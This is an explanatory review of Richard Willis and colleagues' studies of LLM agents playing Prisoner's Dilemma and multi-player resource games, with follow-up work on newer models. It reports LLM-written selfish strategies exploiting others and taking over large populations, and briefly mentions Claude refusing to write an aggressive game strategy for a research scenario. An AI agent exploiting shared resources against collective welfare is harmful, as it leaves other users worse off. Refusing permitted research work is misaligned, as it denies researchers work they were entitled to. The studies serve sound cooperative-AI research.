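# Richard Willis's Studies of LLM Agents in Social Dilemmas, and What They Mean for Cooperative AI and Multi-Agent Risk

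## Why do Willis and his coauthors want to test LLM agents as a group?

Richard Willis, a researcher at King's College London, studies how software agents cooperate or fail to cooperate. He has led two studies of agents that come from large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind products such as ChatGPT. In both, many agents meet in situations where each one gains by acting selfishly but all do worse if everyone does so. The types of agent that earn more then spread at the expense of those that earn less. In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (2025), Willis, Du and colleagues reported that aggressive agents mostly became less common. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026), Willis, Zhao and colleagues found that selfish agents took over in large groups. They have since revised the second paper.

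In these studies, an "agent" is a short program that plays a game using a strategy an LLM has written. The word has a broader sense in the news, where a commercial AI agent is an LLM that acts for its user through tools such as a browser or an email account.

Yali Du of King's College London and Joel Leibo, who works there and at Google DeepMind, coauthored both papers with Willis. Michael Luck, Willis's principal doctoral supervisor according to King's College London's *Richard Willis* page, also coauthored the first, and Jianing Zhao the second. In June 2025 Willis was due to start a postdoc under Du, according to STAI CDT's *Q&A with Richard Willis* (2025), an interview by the centre for safe and trusted AI where he did his doctorate. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, funds the project.

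### Social dilemmas

Game theorists call this kind of situation a social dilemma. In the interview, Willis gives the example of a user who asks an AI assistant to book a doctor's appointment. The assistant can take the earliest slot, which is better for the user, or book a later one and leave the earliest for someone who may be more urgently ill. If every assistant takes the earliest slot it can, the people who most need to see a doctor soon no longer can.

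The textbook model is the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players each choose, without knowing the other's choice, to cooperate or to defect. Cooperating serves the pair; defecting serves the player at the other's expense. The 2025 study used these payoffs, with the row player's points first:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Player defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

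If the other player cooperates, a player earns 5 points by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If the other player defects, a player earns 1 point by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting earns more either way, and the other player can reason identically, so two players who reason correctly get 1 point each when they could have had 3 by both cooperating.

Repeating the game changes the totals because a player can respond to a defection in the next round. Tit-For-Tat, a well-known strategy, cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's last move. Matches in the 2025 study ran for 1,000 rounds. Against Tit-For-Tat, a player who always defects gets 5 points in the first round and 1 point in each of the other 999, for a total of 1,004. A player who always cooperates gets 3,000, and one who alternates between the two moves gets 2,500.

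Cooperating benefits a player here only if there are later rounds and the opponent responds to the player's choices. No reply can follow the last round, so a player who defects there, after 999 rounds of cooperation, ends with 3,002. Against an opponent who always defects, cooperating earns nothing. Game theory therefore does not settle whether a population of repeat players ends up cooperating. That depends on which strategies the others use, which for LLM agents has to be found by testing them.

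### The argument for testing groups

Willis and his coauthors expect people to delegate more decisions to AI assistants, which will seldom check back because they treat a user's attention as scarce. An assistant would ask about preferences in broad terms and settle the details itself, either because events move too fast to consult the user or because the user has delegated too much to keep up with.

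The part about deployment has come true. OpenAI's personal agents, called Dots, can browse the web, send email and make purchases, and on 2 December 2026 the company opened them to subscribers who pay $20 a month (Forlini, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, 2026). By late October, more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up accounts for Muse, Meta's rival agent (Veiga, *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates*, 2026). The part about not checking back holds less well, since Dots ask for approval before sensitive actions (Keverenge, *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*, 2026). In one example from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, the agent starts a refund request only once the user agrees. But a user who approves one refund request still doesn't learn what many other users' agents are asking of the same shop.

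Developers mostly test models one at a time, a practice both papers criticise in their openings. The Prisoner's Dilemma shows what such a test misses. An examiner who watched a single player would judge defecting a sound decision, because it earned that player more than cooperating would have. The examiner would see the loss only by adding up everyone's payoffs. AISI's *Advancing the field of systemic AI safety*, the programme that funds Willis's current project, similarly sets out to study societal risks "beyond the capabilities of individual models". At a minimum, Willis and his colleagues would like a model to withstand exploitation by aggressive players and to form cooperative alliances with copies of itself.

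Making agents more capable does not solve the problem. Willis and his coauthors give the example of an API, an interface through which programs request data or services, that accepts only a limited number of requests in a given time. An agent serves its user well by sending as many requests as it can, while one that holds back keeps the service available for others. If all the agents send as many as they can, the service degrades for everyone, and a more capable agent would only use up the remaining capacity faster.

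The revised 2026 paper adds a real example, in which AI crawlers overload small code-hosting sites. These crawlers are programs that copy web pages in bulk to collect training data for LLMs. In March 2025 they disrupted SourceHut, a site where programmers store and share code. SourceHut blocked several cloud providers outright, including Google and Microsoft, and told its users "we are running out of ideas" (SourceHut, 2025). After a week it settled on software that makes a visitor's browser solve a small computational puzzle before a page loads. But in June 2026 SourceHut reported that a network of crawlers had got around its usual defences, and it switched off large parts of its web service to keep the rest running (SourceHut, 2026).

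The SourceHut case supports Willis and his coauthors' argument only loosely. The crawlers gather data for whoever trains the models, not for individual users, and nothing in SourceHut's account suggests that an LLM decided how heavily to load the site. Most of the harm also fell on SourceHut and its ordinary visitors. In a social dilemma, the selfish parties themselves end up worse off, but the crawlers' operators may not have. The case does support the more modest point that uncoordinated automated demand can overwhelm a shared service within days.

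Competition could turn an occasional bad outcome into a trend. If aggressive agents do better for their users, other users will switch to them, and developers who want customers will supply them. In the interview with STAI CDT, Willis said that competition might push developers towards assistants that put their users' interests above everything else. In the full 2025 paper, competitive pressures "could potentially drive" systems towards poor outcomes, while in the three-page conference version, *Will Systems of LLM Agents Lead to Cooperation* by Willis, Du and Leibo (2025), they "can drive" them there. The first, more cautious wording is better, because the trend depends on aggressive agents doing better for their users. Both studies test this condition by simulating selection pressure, the tendency of strategies with higher payoffs to be copied and of those with lower payoffs to disappear.

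### Strategies as code

Researchers usually have an LLM play a game by showing it the history of play and asking for its next move each round. Willis and his coauthors instead ask it for a complete strategy before the game begins.

They first choose an attitude and prompt the LLM to give its strategy that attitude. In 2025 the attitudes were aggressive, cooperative and neutral. In 2026 they were exploitative and collective. In the revised paper, the researchers rename the exploitative attitude "selfish" and prompt for each attitude with a set of synonyms, such as "opportunistic" or "benevolent". They deliberately leave these words undefined because they expect real users will also give a broad direction and let the model interpret it.

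The LLM then reads the rules and payoffs and describes a strategy in plain language. In 2026 the team prompted it to specify exactly when the strategy cooperates and what it does in the first and last rounds. In 2025 the team also varied the form of the request. In one version, they asked the LLM to criticise and rewrite its first draft. In another, they presented the game as a story, such as a negotiation over trade protocols, before revealing the rules. Next, an LLM turns the description into a Python function that takes the history of the game and returns one of two moves, cooperate or defect. The code then plays every round without the LLM.

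Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, wrote one of the programs in the revised 2026 paper after being instructed to be "individualistic". The program plays a game in which each player either cooperates by paying into a common pot or defects by not paying. It defects in the first two rounds and the last one. In the other rounds, it defects if fewer than two opponents paid in the previous round. Otherwise it cooperates with probability (*m* − 1)/*n*, where *m* is the number of opponents who paid in and *n* is the number of players. In a group of four where all three opponents paid in, it therefore cooperates about half the time. The same model's "altruistic" program starts by cooperating and continues as long as at least half its opponents do. When almost nobody pays in, it still cooperates a quarter of the time.

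The two studies differ in which model writes the code. In the 2025 study, ChatGPT-4o translated every strategy into Python, including those that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had devised, because the researchers were not testing programming skill. They also fixed bugs by hand where the intention was clear. In the 2026 study, each model coded its own strategies, and the team left faulty logic uncorrected so that the results would reflect what the model produces. A model's result in that study therefore depends partly on its programming skill. Two of the weaker models, Llama 3.1 70b and Mistral 7b, could not turn some of their own descriptions into working code, and Willis and colleagues think this probably biased those models' sets towards simpler strategies.

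Willis and his coauthors have LLMs write strategies in code partly because LLMs had played badly when choosing each move themselves. They cite a 2024 analysis by Caoyun Fan and coauthors, who found that LLMs failed to spot even basic patterns, such as an opponent who mirrors their moves. Mirroring is what makes it worthwhile to cooperate with Tit-For-Tat, so a player that misses it can miss the reason to cooperate. A strategy in code can include a routine that looks for such patterns, and Willis and his coauthors found one in many of the strategies that their two LLMs wrote. Of their reasons for using code, this one is the most likely to be out of date, because models have improved a great deal since early 2024.

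A user or developer can also read a strategy written as code, test it against trial opponents, and reject it before it acts on anyone's behalf. This is much harder with a model that makes a new decision in every round.

The 2026 paper adds a practical reason, which is scale. A 20-round game among 256 agents takes 5,120 moves, and in one set of experiments the researchers averaged 200 such games for every mix of agents, so each point on a graph required more than a million moves. Few university groups could pay for an LLM query for each move. Because the agents were code instead, the analysis in the revised paper ran on one server with 32 virtual processors. The drawback is that the agents cannot talk to one another or reconsider partway through a game.

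### From dual-use skills to a race to the bottom

In 2025, Willis and his coauthors were mainly worried about models' social skills. They borrowed the term "differential capabilities" from a 2020 paper by Allan Dafoe and coauthors on cooperative AI, the study of how AI systems can work well with each other and with people when their interests partly conflict. Willis and his coauthors use the term for social skills that can serve both pro-social and anti-social ends. For instance, recognising an opponent's pattern of play helps an agent sustain cooperation, but also helps it work out how much exploitation that opponent will tolerate. They therefore wanted to track the gap between how well a model cooperates and how well it exploits. They saw anything that improves aggressive strategies without improving cooperative ones as a warning sign, and they thought that asking an LLM to criticise and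 rewrite its own strategy had this effect. Their advice, largely for developers, was to measure this balance in each new model before releasing it.

The February 2026 version keeps the idea of dual-use skills without the label, and focuses on the population rather than the single model. Willis and his coauthors warn that deploying autonomous agents "may trigger a race to the bottom". A model that excels at exploitation may sell well because its strategies beat the alternatives, while the group as a whole becomes worse off. This problem is harder to leave to developers, because a company that trains restraint into its model risks losing customers to one that does not. Willis and his coauthors still suggest that developers build in a bias towards collective welfare, through training or default instructions. They compare this to existing safeguards against misuse, which also disadvantage the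 individual user in some way.

They now also address the people who design the systems where agents interact, and ask them to put in place "mechanisms or institutions to sustain cooperation". The 2025 paper had mentioned system design only in general terms. For Willis, this is a return to an older interest. According to STAI CDT's profile *Richard Willis*, he wrote his doctorate on how an environment's incentives shape cooperation between agents, with the aim of designing mechanisms that encourage it. Research on such mechanisms among humans goes back decades, to the work of Elinor Ostrom and others on how communities govern shared resources. The 2026 paper leaves it to later work to find out which of these mechanisms would carry over to LLM agents.

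## Does selection favour aggressive LLM strategies in two-player games?

Selection mostly did not favour aggressive strategies in the 2025 study by Willis and colleagues, which tested ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two popular models that OpenAI and Anthropic have since replaced. In most of the simulated populations, aggressive strategies earned less than the others and usually died out. Another researcher later repeated the experiment with eight newer models and found much the same when every move was carried out as intended. When moves sometimes went wrong, aggressive strategies did better, and with some models they became more common.

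The 2025 team collected 25 strategies for each combination of attitude, model and prompt style. The three prompt styles were Default (the plain request), Refine (with self-critique) and Prose (with the game disguised as a story).

The strategies largely matched their labels. Under the Default prompt, ChatGPT-4o's aggressive strategies cooperated in 26% to 30% of rounds, depending on the opponent, and typically opened by defecting. Cooperative and neutral strategies mostly resembled Tit-For-Tat and cooperated with each other at least 99% of the time. Claude often refused to write an aggressive strategy when one story cast the players as academics who could hide findings from a colleague, so the team changed the setting to commercial engineering.

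### The Moran process

To simulate selection pressure, Willis and colleagues used a Moran process, a standard model from evolutionary biology. It starts with 12 players, each with one of the three attitudes, and repeats these steps:

1. Every player plays a match against each of the other 11. For each match, it draws one of the 25 strategies for its attitude at random.
2. The simulation picks one player to copy, with a probability proportional to its total payoff.
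3. The copy replaces a player picked purely at random.

The run stops when all 12 players share an attitude. If they are all aggressive, the population has reached an aggressive equilibrium.

Luck plays a large part in so small a population. If all three attitudes earned the same, each would take over in proportion to its starting share. Aggression would therefore win 33% of runs that start with four players of each attitude, and 67% of runs that start with eight aggressive players, two cooperative and two neutral. Selection favours aggression only if it wins more often than that. The team ran the process 100 times for each combination of model, prompt and starting population, with these percentages ending in an aggressive equilibrium:

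| Model and prompt | Balanced start (33%) | Balanced, with noise | Aggressive majority (67%) | Aggressive majority, with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **ChatGPT-4o, Default** | 14 | 16 | 66 | 59 |
| **ChatGPT-4o, Refine** | 19 | 28 | 49 | 63 |
| **ChatGPT-4o, Prose** | 13 | 23 | 35 | 60 |
| **Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Default** | 4 | 15 | 36 | 41 |
| **Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Refine** | 16 | 37 | 50 | 60 |
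| **Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Prose** | 14 | 17 | 41 | 61 |

Only one of the 24 figures, 37% for Claude with the Refine prompt and noise, is above the starting share. With 100 runs, chance typically moves a result by about 5 points, so this is not evidence that aggression had an advantage. All 100 runs also drew on the same 25 strategies per attitude, so more runs with those strategies would not show whether another batch from the same model would have done better or worse.

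### When aggression breaks even

ChatGPT-4o's 66% stands out because aggression there did almost exactly as well as chance. The payoffs explain why. Under the Default prompt without noise, ChatGPT-4o's strategies earned these average points per round:

| Opponent | Aggressive player earns | Cooperative player earns | Neutral player earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Aggressive** | 1.81 | 1.55 | 1.55 |
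| **Cooperative** | 2.09 | 3.00 | 2.99 |
| **Neutral** | 2.26 | 2.99 | 2.99 |

An aggressive player beats a cooperative opponent by 2.09 to 1.55, but two cooperative players earn 3 each. Aggression is the better choice only against another aggressive player, where it earns 1.81 and cooperation earns 1.55. How well aggression does overall therefore depends on how many players are aggressive.

Willis and colleagues do not work out the averages for each population, but these can be calculated from the table. In a balanced population, an aggressive player meets three aggressive, four cooperative and four neutral opponents. It averages (3 × 1.81 + 4 × 2.09 + 4 × 2.26) / 11, or about 2.08 points a round, while cooperative and neutral players average about 2.47. The next player to be copied is still aggressive about 30% of the time, compared with 33% if all earned the same. This small handicap adds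 up over many replacements, and aggressive players won only 14% of these runs.

With eight aggressive players, two cooperative and two neutral, an aggressive player averages (7 × 1.81 + 2 × 2.09 + 2 × 2.26) / 11, or 1.94. A cooperative player averages (8 × 1.55 + 3.00 + 2 × 2.99) / 11, which is also 1.94, and so does a neutral one, so selection neither favours nor disfavours aggression. If the aggressive share grows further, aggressive players do better than the others. With ten aggressive players and one of each other type, the aggressive players average 1.88 and the others 1.68. This is why Willis and colleagues warned in the conference version that aggressive equilibria could be self-sustaining.

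Claude's aggressive strategies had no such advantage. Under the Default prompt, they earned 1.42 against cooperative opponents, who earned 1.41, so they lowered both sides' payoffs without exploiting anyone. Even in a population with eight aggressive players, they averaged about 1.51, while the cooperative and neutral players earned more than 1.8. Willis et al. concluded that Claude was worse than ChatGPT-4o at writing effective aggressive strategies. The result is therefore reassuring only while Claude remains weak at writing them.

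### Noise

In half the simulations, each player's move had a 10% chance of flipping to the opposite one, to represent mistakes in carrying out a decision. With this noise, aggressive equilibria were more common in 11 of the 12 comparisons. Willis and colleagues suggest that noise hides aggression, because a defection after a run of cooperation, which would otherwise have to be deliberate, may be an accident. This weakens the case for retaliating, so a restrained aggressor can defect more without being punished.

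Judging by the payoffs, a second cause is that noise also hurts cooperation. With noise, two players who always intended to cooperate would still average 2.89 points a round. But Claude's cooperative strategies under the Default prompt fell from 2.99 to 2.07 against each other, because they responded to accidental defections with long spells of mutual defection. Once every type of player earns about 2 points, selection doesn't strongly favour any of them, and results drift back towards the starting shares. This accounts for the 37% figure. In that population, aggressive players averaged about 2.03 points, cooperative ones 2.06 and neutral ones 2.12, so aggressive players won more than their share of runs despite earning slightly less than the others.

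### Self-critique

Willis and colleagues worried most about the Refine prompt, which had ChatGPT-4o criticise and rewrite its strategies. This raised the aggressive strategies' payoff against cooperative opponents from 2.09 to 2.57. Cooperative strategies already earned almost the maximum from each other, so the gap between the two payoffs narrowed. The researchers concluded that ChatGPT-4o with self-critique showed "a significant risk of converging to aggressive equilibria", particularly when the population started with an aggressive majority.

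Their results do not support this. Without noise, populations that started with an aggressive majority reached an aggressive equilibrium in 49% of runs under Refine and 66% under Default. With noise, the figures were 63% and 59%, too close to tell apart with 100 runs. Self-critique raised the payoffs of aggressive strategies by making them cooperate more, which also helped their opponents. Cooperative players, for example, earned 2.53 against them instead of 1.55. Under Refine, aggression earned less than either alternative against every type of opponent, so users had no reason to choose it, even in a mostly aggressive population.

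An aggressive equilibrium was also less harmful under Refine, since aggressive players earned 2.20 points a round when playing one another instead of 1.81. Counting aggressive equilibria doesn't capture this difference, because a population that cooperates half the time counts the same as one that never cooperates.

### Newer models

Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) extended the experiment to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, with 500 runs per condition. When the population started balanced and there was no noise, the most common outcome was an all-cooperative population in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and prompt, and an all-neutral population in the other two.

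The 10 out of 12 result is weaker than it sounds, because neutral and cooperative strategies behave so similarly that chance largely decides which of them wins. The more informative result is that aggressive strategies finished below their starting share in every noiseless case, whether the population began balanced or with an aggressive majority.

Noise seems to have given aggression a real advantage, at least for Gemini 2.5 Flash. With noise, the model's populations that started with an aggressive majority ended aggressive in 77% of runs under Prose and 73% under Refine. Those that started balanced ended aggressive in 40% of runs under Prose. Chance typically shifts a result by only about 2 percentage points over 500 runs, so it is unlikely to explain these figures.

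The worry about self-critique also applies more to the newer models than to ChatGPT-4o. Without noise, Claude Sonnet 4.6 populations ended with an aggressive majority in 12% of runs under Default and 59% under Refine, and the share also rose for the other three models. But Claude's aggressive strategies cooperated more with each other under Refine. They earned 2.43 points a round from each other, compared with 1.00 under Default, which is constant mutual defection. If neutral populations earn about what cooperative ones do, the average population earned roughly 2.7 points a round under either prompt, because aggressive majorities were far more common under Refine but also far less harmful.

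Although Zúñiga Bolívar describes the protocol as identical to the original, each provider's own model turned its strategies into code, whereas the 2025 team had used ChatGPT-4o throughout. Differences between providers may therefore partly reflect how well their models program.

*Not a Monolith* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026), a follow-up published in August, removed this problem by having GPT-5.4 Mini code the strategies of four Chinese models: DeepSeek V4 Pro, Qwen3-Max, Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5.1. Without noise, aggression won at most 23% of runs from a balanced start. With noise, its share of wins exceeded its starting share in 7 of 12 cases with a balanced start and 6 of 12 with an aggressive majority, reaching 80% for GLM-5.1. As a check, a second model recoded about a tenth of the strategies. The share of aggressive equilibria changed by at most 4 percentage points, but the most common outcome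 switched between cooperative and neutral in 5 of the 12 balanced cases.

The two extensions support the 2025 result for populations that make no mistakes but weaken it for those that do. They are also in tension with Willis and colleagues' later finding that selfish agents take over in large groups. Zúñiga Bolívar leaves open whether group size or the way strategies spread explains the difference.

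### Differences between providers

Zúñiga Bolívar found that a model's provider predicted outcomes better than its generation did. Gemini 2.5 Flash was the most prone to aggressive takeovers, and GPT-5.4 Mini was the most cooperative. Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) had reported a similar contrast in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, using a different set-up in which smaller, older models chose each move themselves and the populations also contained classic strategies such as Tit-For-Tat. Google's models cooperated less than OpenAI's in all seven of their tournaments.

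The size of the difference depended on how long the players expected a match to last. When each round had a 10% chance of being the last, Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 85% of the time and GPT-4o mini 88%. When the chance was 75%, Gemini cooperated 2% of the time and GPT-4o mini 96%. In that tournament, Gemini grew from 2 players to 16 out of 24, while GPT-4o mini died out. A player who expects a match to end almost at once has little reason to cooperate, though Payne and Alloui-Cros call Gemini "ruthless". They also ran each tournament only once.

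In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) had models play another game, the Donor Game, in which one player gives up some resources and another receives double the amount. No two players meet more than once, so a player who gives can benefit only through reputation. After each generation, the richer half survived, and new players saw the survivors' strategies before writing their own. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's populations ended up richest on average, followed by Gemini 1.5 Flash and then OpenAI's GPT-4o, whose players gave less and less. But Claude's lead was unreliable, since cooperation failed to develop in two of its five runs.

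A provider's name is therefore a poor guide to how its agents will behave in a new situation. In Zúñiga Bolívar's own results, the two Google models differed from each other more than some models from rival companies did.

### Where the cooperative bias comes from

Willis and colleagues found that both of their models wrote neutral strategies that were about as cooperative as the cooperative ones. Either the models could not distinguish the two attitudes in this game, or they were biased towards cooperation unless told otherwise. The researchers suggested that such a bias might come from fine-tuning, the later training in which developers adjust a model to follow instructions and reflect human values. They did not test this. That would have required comparing the models before and after fine-tuning, and OpenAI and Anthropic had not released the earlier versions.

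Researchers have since made the comparison with small open models, and the results are evidence against the hypothesis. In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026) measured which move Llama-3-8B favoured at each stage of its internal processing. Over these stages, the model without instruction tuning came to favour cooperation almost completely. The instruction-tuned version developed a similar preference, but its last stage cut the probability of cooperating to 39%.

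*Coopshift* (Liu, Du and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University, 2026) compared seven families of models before and after fine-tuning. In a three-player version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, with the last 40 rounds visible and the payoffs most favourable to cooperation, the original models cooperated 54% of the time. This fell to 16% after a first stage of fine-tuning and 12% after a further stage. The 54% may not reflect a real preference for cooperation, though, because it barely moved when the researchers changed the payoffs, as one would expect if the models were choosing almost at random.

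If fine-tuning had given models a general preference for cooperating, they should also cooperate when they play only one round. *CoopEval* and *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) found that recent models almost always defect in one-round games. GPT-4o is an exception, but only because it picks between the two moves more or less at random. Both studies looked at single moves, so a model might still lean towards cooperation when it writes a whole strategy.

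A likelier explanation is that the models recognise the repeated game and use its best-known strategy. Willis and colleagues observed that both cooperative and neutral strategies broadly followed Tit-For-Tat, and that the models used game theory even when the prompt disguised the game as a story. If so, the apparent cooperative bias is mostly competent play in a game where a player can target punishment at the opponent who defected, and it may not carry over to games where that is impossible.

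## What changes when hundreds of agents share one resource?

When a player responds to defection by no longer cooperating, this hurts only the defector in a two-player game, but in a larger group it also hurts everyone who cooperated. Willis and colleagues built their 2026 study around games with this problem. The agents kept much of the benefit of cooperation in groups of 4 but lost most of it in groups of 64.

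### The three games

Each game lasts 20 rounds. In every round, all players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect, and they can see what everyone did in earlier rounds.

In the public goods game, a player cooperates by contributing 1 point to a pot. The game doubles the pot and divides it equally among all *n* players, including those who kept their point. A player's payoff for the round is 2 × (number of contributors) / *n*, plus 1 if the player kept their point. Everyone earns 2 if all contribute and 1 if nobody does.

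A player who contributes one point gets back only 2/*n* of a point from that contribution. In a group of 4, the player gets back half a point and so loses 0.5 overall. In a group of 64, the player gets back about 0.03 and loses about 0.97. The larger group almost doubles the player's loss from cooperating, but the contribution still adds one point to the group's total.

The collective risk game models a disaster that a group can avert if enough members contribute. If at least half the players contribute 1 point each, everyone receives 2. If fewer do, nobody receives anything and the contributors lose their points. The best result is for exactly half to contribute, which gives an average of 2.5 points. A player's contribution changes the outcome only when the group is exactly one contributor short. If the other players each decide by tossing a coin, this happens 38% of the time in a group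 of 4 and 10% in a group of 64, so a player who contributes loses an average of 0.25 points in the smaller group and 0.80 in the larger.

The common pool game represents a resource that regrows, such as a fishery. From a full stock, a cooperator takes 2 points and a defector takes 4. If everyone cooperates, they take half the stock and it recovers fully by the next round. If everyone defects, they empty it in the first round and earn nothing in the remaining 19 rounds. A single defector in a group of 4 shrinks the next round's stock by 16%. In a group of 64, the loss is less than 1%, so defecting barely reduces what the defector can earn later.

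Some of the effect of group size therefore comes from the rules and would appear whoever was playing. The 2026 study does not isolate that part, because it keeps the multiplier fixed as the group grows. Its February version also tried a multiplier of 3 in the public goods game and found similar behaviour, but with that multiplier, a player who contributes in a group of 64 still loses 0.95 points. Reducing the loss to 0.5 points would require a multiplier of 32.

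### Results in the revised version

The revised paper tests Claude Haiku 4.5, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini. Each model wrote 512 strategies for each attitude, selfish or collective, in each game. Willis and colleagues then simulated 512 users, each with a model and an attitude. The users' agents play in randomly formed groups, and users tend to switch to the model and attitude of peers who earn more, a process the researchers call cultural evolution. The "hundreds" in the paper's title describes the population better than the groups, since at most 64 agents share a game in these simulations.

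They report the result as welfare efficiency, which places the group's total payoff on a scale from the worst possible in that game (0%) to the best possible (100%). The last column, calculated from the payoff rules, gives the score of a group of 64 in which nobody ever cooperates:

| Game | Groups of 4 | Groups of 64 | Groups of 64, nobody cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Public goods** | 65% | 4% | 0% |
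| **Collective risk** | 57% | 23% | 24% |
| **Common pool** | 91% | 15% | 0% |

In the public goods game, each contribution adds one point to the total, so efficiency equals the share of cooperative moves. That share fell from 65% to 4%. The 23% efficiency in the collective risk game is just as bad. The worst outcome in that game is to fall one contributor short, so a group that never contributes still scores 24%.

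Selfish users took over in the large groups. In a supplementary run with almost the same efficiency figures, they made up 80% to 91% of the population in groups of 64, depending on the game. GPT-5.4 Mini's selfish strategies alone made up 66% of the population in the public goods game and 79% in the collective risk game. In groups of 4, users with the collective attitude made up 40% of the population in the public goods game, 19% in the collective risk game and 54% in the common pool game.

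However, a selfish majority did not always do damage. When the researchers made users more responsive to differences in payoff, Gemini's selfish strategies reached 87% of the population in the common pool game with groups of 4, yet welfare efficiency was 94%, higher than in the main results. Those strategies must have held back most of the time, presumably because overharvesting in so small a group soon reduces a player's own harvest. As with the self-critical aggressive strategies of 2025, the label alone is a poor guide to how much harm a strategy does.

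Large groups remained less efficient than small ones whether users responded weakly or strongly to differences in payoffs. In the public goods game, weak imitation gave 71% efficiency in groups of 4 and 19% in groups of 64, while strong imitation gave 49% in groups of 4 and 1% in groups of 64.

### Why small groups protect cooperation

Willis and colleagues attribute the better results in small groups to group selection. Within any group in the public goods game, a defector earns one more point per round than a cooperator. But a group of cooperators earns more than a group of defectors, and users compare their earnings with those of users in other groups. If enough cooperators end up together, they can earn more than the average defector, and other users will copy them.

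Small groups make this much more likely. If half of all users choose the collective attitude, a random group of 4 has a 1 in 16 chance of consisting entirely of such users. For a group of 64, the chance is about 1 in 18 billion billion. Larger groups also give an unusually cooperative group fewer chances to form, since a population of 512 divides into 128 groups of 4 but only 8 groups of 64.

A simplified example shows the effect of group size. Suppose that in the public goods game, collective strategies contribute in the first round and continue only if everyone else contributed, while selfish strategies never contribute. In a group of 4, a collective player loses 0.5 points in the first round but has a one-in-eight chance of meeting three others like itself, in which case it gains an extra point in each of the remaining 19 rounds. On average, it finishes about 1.9 points ahead of a selfish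 player. In a group of 6, it finishes slightly behind. In a group of 64, it loses 0.97 points in the first round and has no realistic chance of recovering them.

Many LLM-written strategies are more forgiving than this. Claude's "altruistic" program, for example, keeps contributing as long as half its opponents do. This sustains cooperation in a mixed group, but it also lets the other half benefit without contributing.

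Group selection should help most in the common pool game, where the payoffs of cooperative and selfish groups differ most. Over 20 rounds, a player in a fully cooperative group earns 40 points and a player in a fully selfish one earns 4. In the public goods game, the figures are 40 and 20.

LLMs that choose each move themselves face the same two opposing forces. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) had groups of four agents, each running OpenAI's GPT-4o or o1, play ten rounds of a public goods game. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o because it contributed less. But all-o1 groups earned an average of 740 points, compared with 3,932 for all-GPT-4o groups.

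### What changed since February

The February version tested six models: Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5 Mini, DeepSeek R1, Llama 3.1 70b and Mistral 7b. Its prompts used the single words "exploitative" and "collective", where later prompts used sets of synonyms. Its copying rule was also harsher. After each generation, the 64 highest-earning users kept their strategies. Everyone else copied the model and attitude of another user, chosen with probability proportional to payoff, and 10% of these choices then changed at random.

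Exploitative strategies won in nearly every setting. In groups of 64, Claude's exploitative strategies won 298 of 300 runs. The exception was the common pool game in groups of 4, where collective strategies won all 100 runs, 91 of them with Gemini.

| Game | Groups of 4, February | Groups of 64, February |
|---|---|---|
| **Public goods** | 20% | 12% |
| **Collective risk** | 52% | 20% |
| **Common pool** | 73% | 5% |

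So large groups do badly in both versions. The results differ for the public goods game in groups of 4, where efficiency was 20% in the February version and 65% in the revision. The models, the wording and the copying rule all changed at once, so the comparison cannot show which of them caused the difference. The harsher copying rule is a plausible cause, because the very highest earners in this game are defectors who happen to land among cooperators.

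The ranking of models also changed between versions. Claude Haiku 4.5 is in both, but in the revision GPT-5.4 Mini's selfish strategies overtook Claude's in most of the large-group games. Developers should therefore give little weight to which model "wins" such a simulation.

### How the models differ in self-play

The February paper also reports self-play, in which agents from a single model play in groups of 4 to 256 without copying one another. Willis and colleagues varied how many agents had the exploitative attitude and measured the group's payoff.

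In the public goods game, groups of exploitative Claude agents earned the minimum possible. Their strategies were nearly all alike and nearly always defected. Groups of DeepSeek agents did well even when every agent was exploitative. With Gemini and GPT-5 Mini, payoffs rose only once most agents had the collective attitude.

Claude also produced the best result in the common pool game. It was the only model whose fully collective groups achieved the maximum at every size. It therefore wrote both the most destructive and the most successful strategies, depending on what the researchers asked for.

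GPT-5 Mini failed in an unusual way in the collective risk game, where only half the group needs to contribute. Despite an explicit warning in the prompt against relying on a schedule, it often wrote strategies that took turns, typically by having even-numbered players contribute in even rounds. This would be ideal if everyone followed the same schedule, but the agents could not communicate and each program had its own. When others did not contribute on time, the programs defected to punish them. Payoffs collapsed in groups of 16 or more, even when most of the agents were trying to help the group.

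### Do newer or reasoning models cooperate less?

According to the abstract of the February version, newer models tend to produce worse outcomes than older ones when agents put individual gain first. This claim does not appear in the revision, which covers only recent models.

The February evidence for it was weak. Mistral 7b, the oldest model, did comparatively well in exploitative groups largely because it did not follow the instruction to exploit others. The average difference between its exploitative and collective strategies was only a tenth of the variation within each set, compared with 1.4 times the variation for Claude in the public goods game. A model that cannot follow a request to exploit others is safer in this one respect, but it would be just as unresponsive to a request to cooperate.

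Age was also hard to separate from reasoning, the step-by-step working that some models do before answering, because the two oldest models, Mistral and Llama, were the only two that did not reason. In the common pool game, they did better than Claude, Gemini and GPT-5 Mini unless most agents were collective. Willis and colleagues noted that this fitted earlier evidence that reasoning can impair cooperation. DeepSeek R1 is an exception, since it reasons and was the most robust model in the public goods game. But its robustness may depend on the prompt, because its strategies shifted more than any other model's when the team reworded the request.

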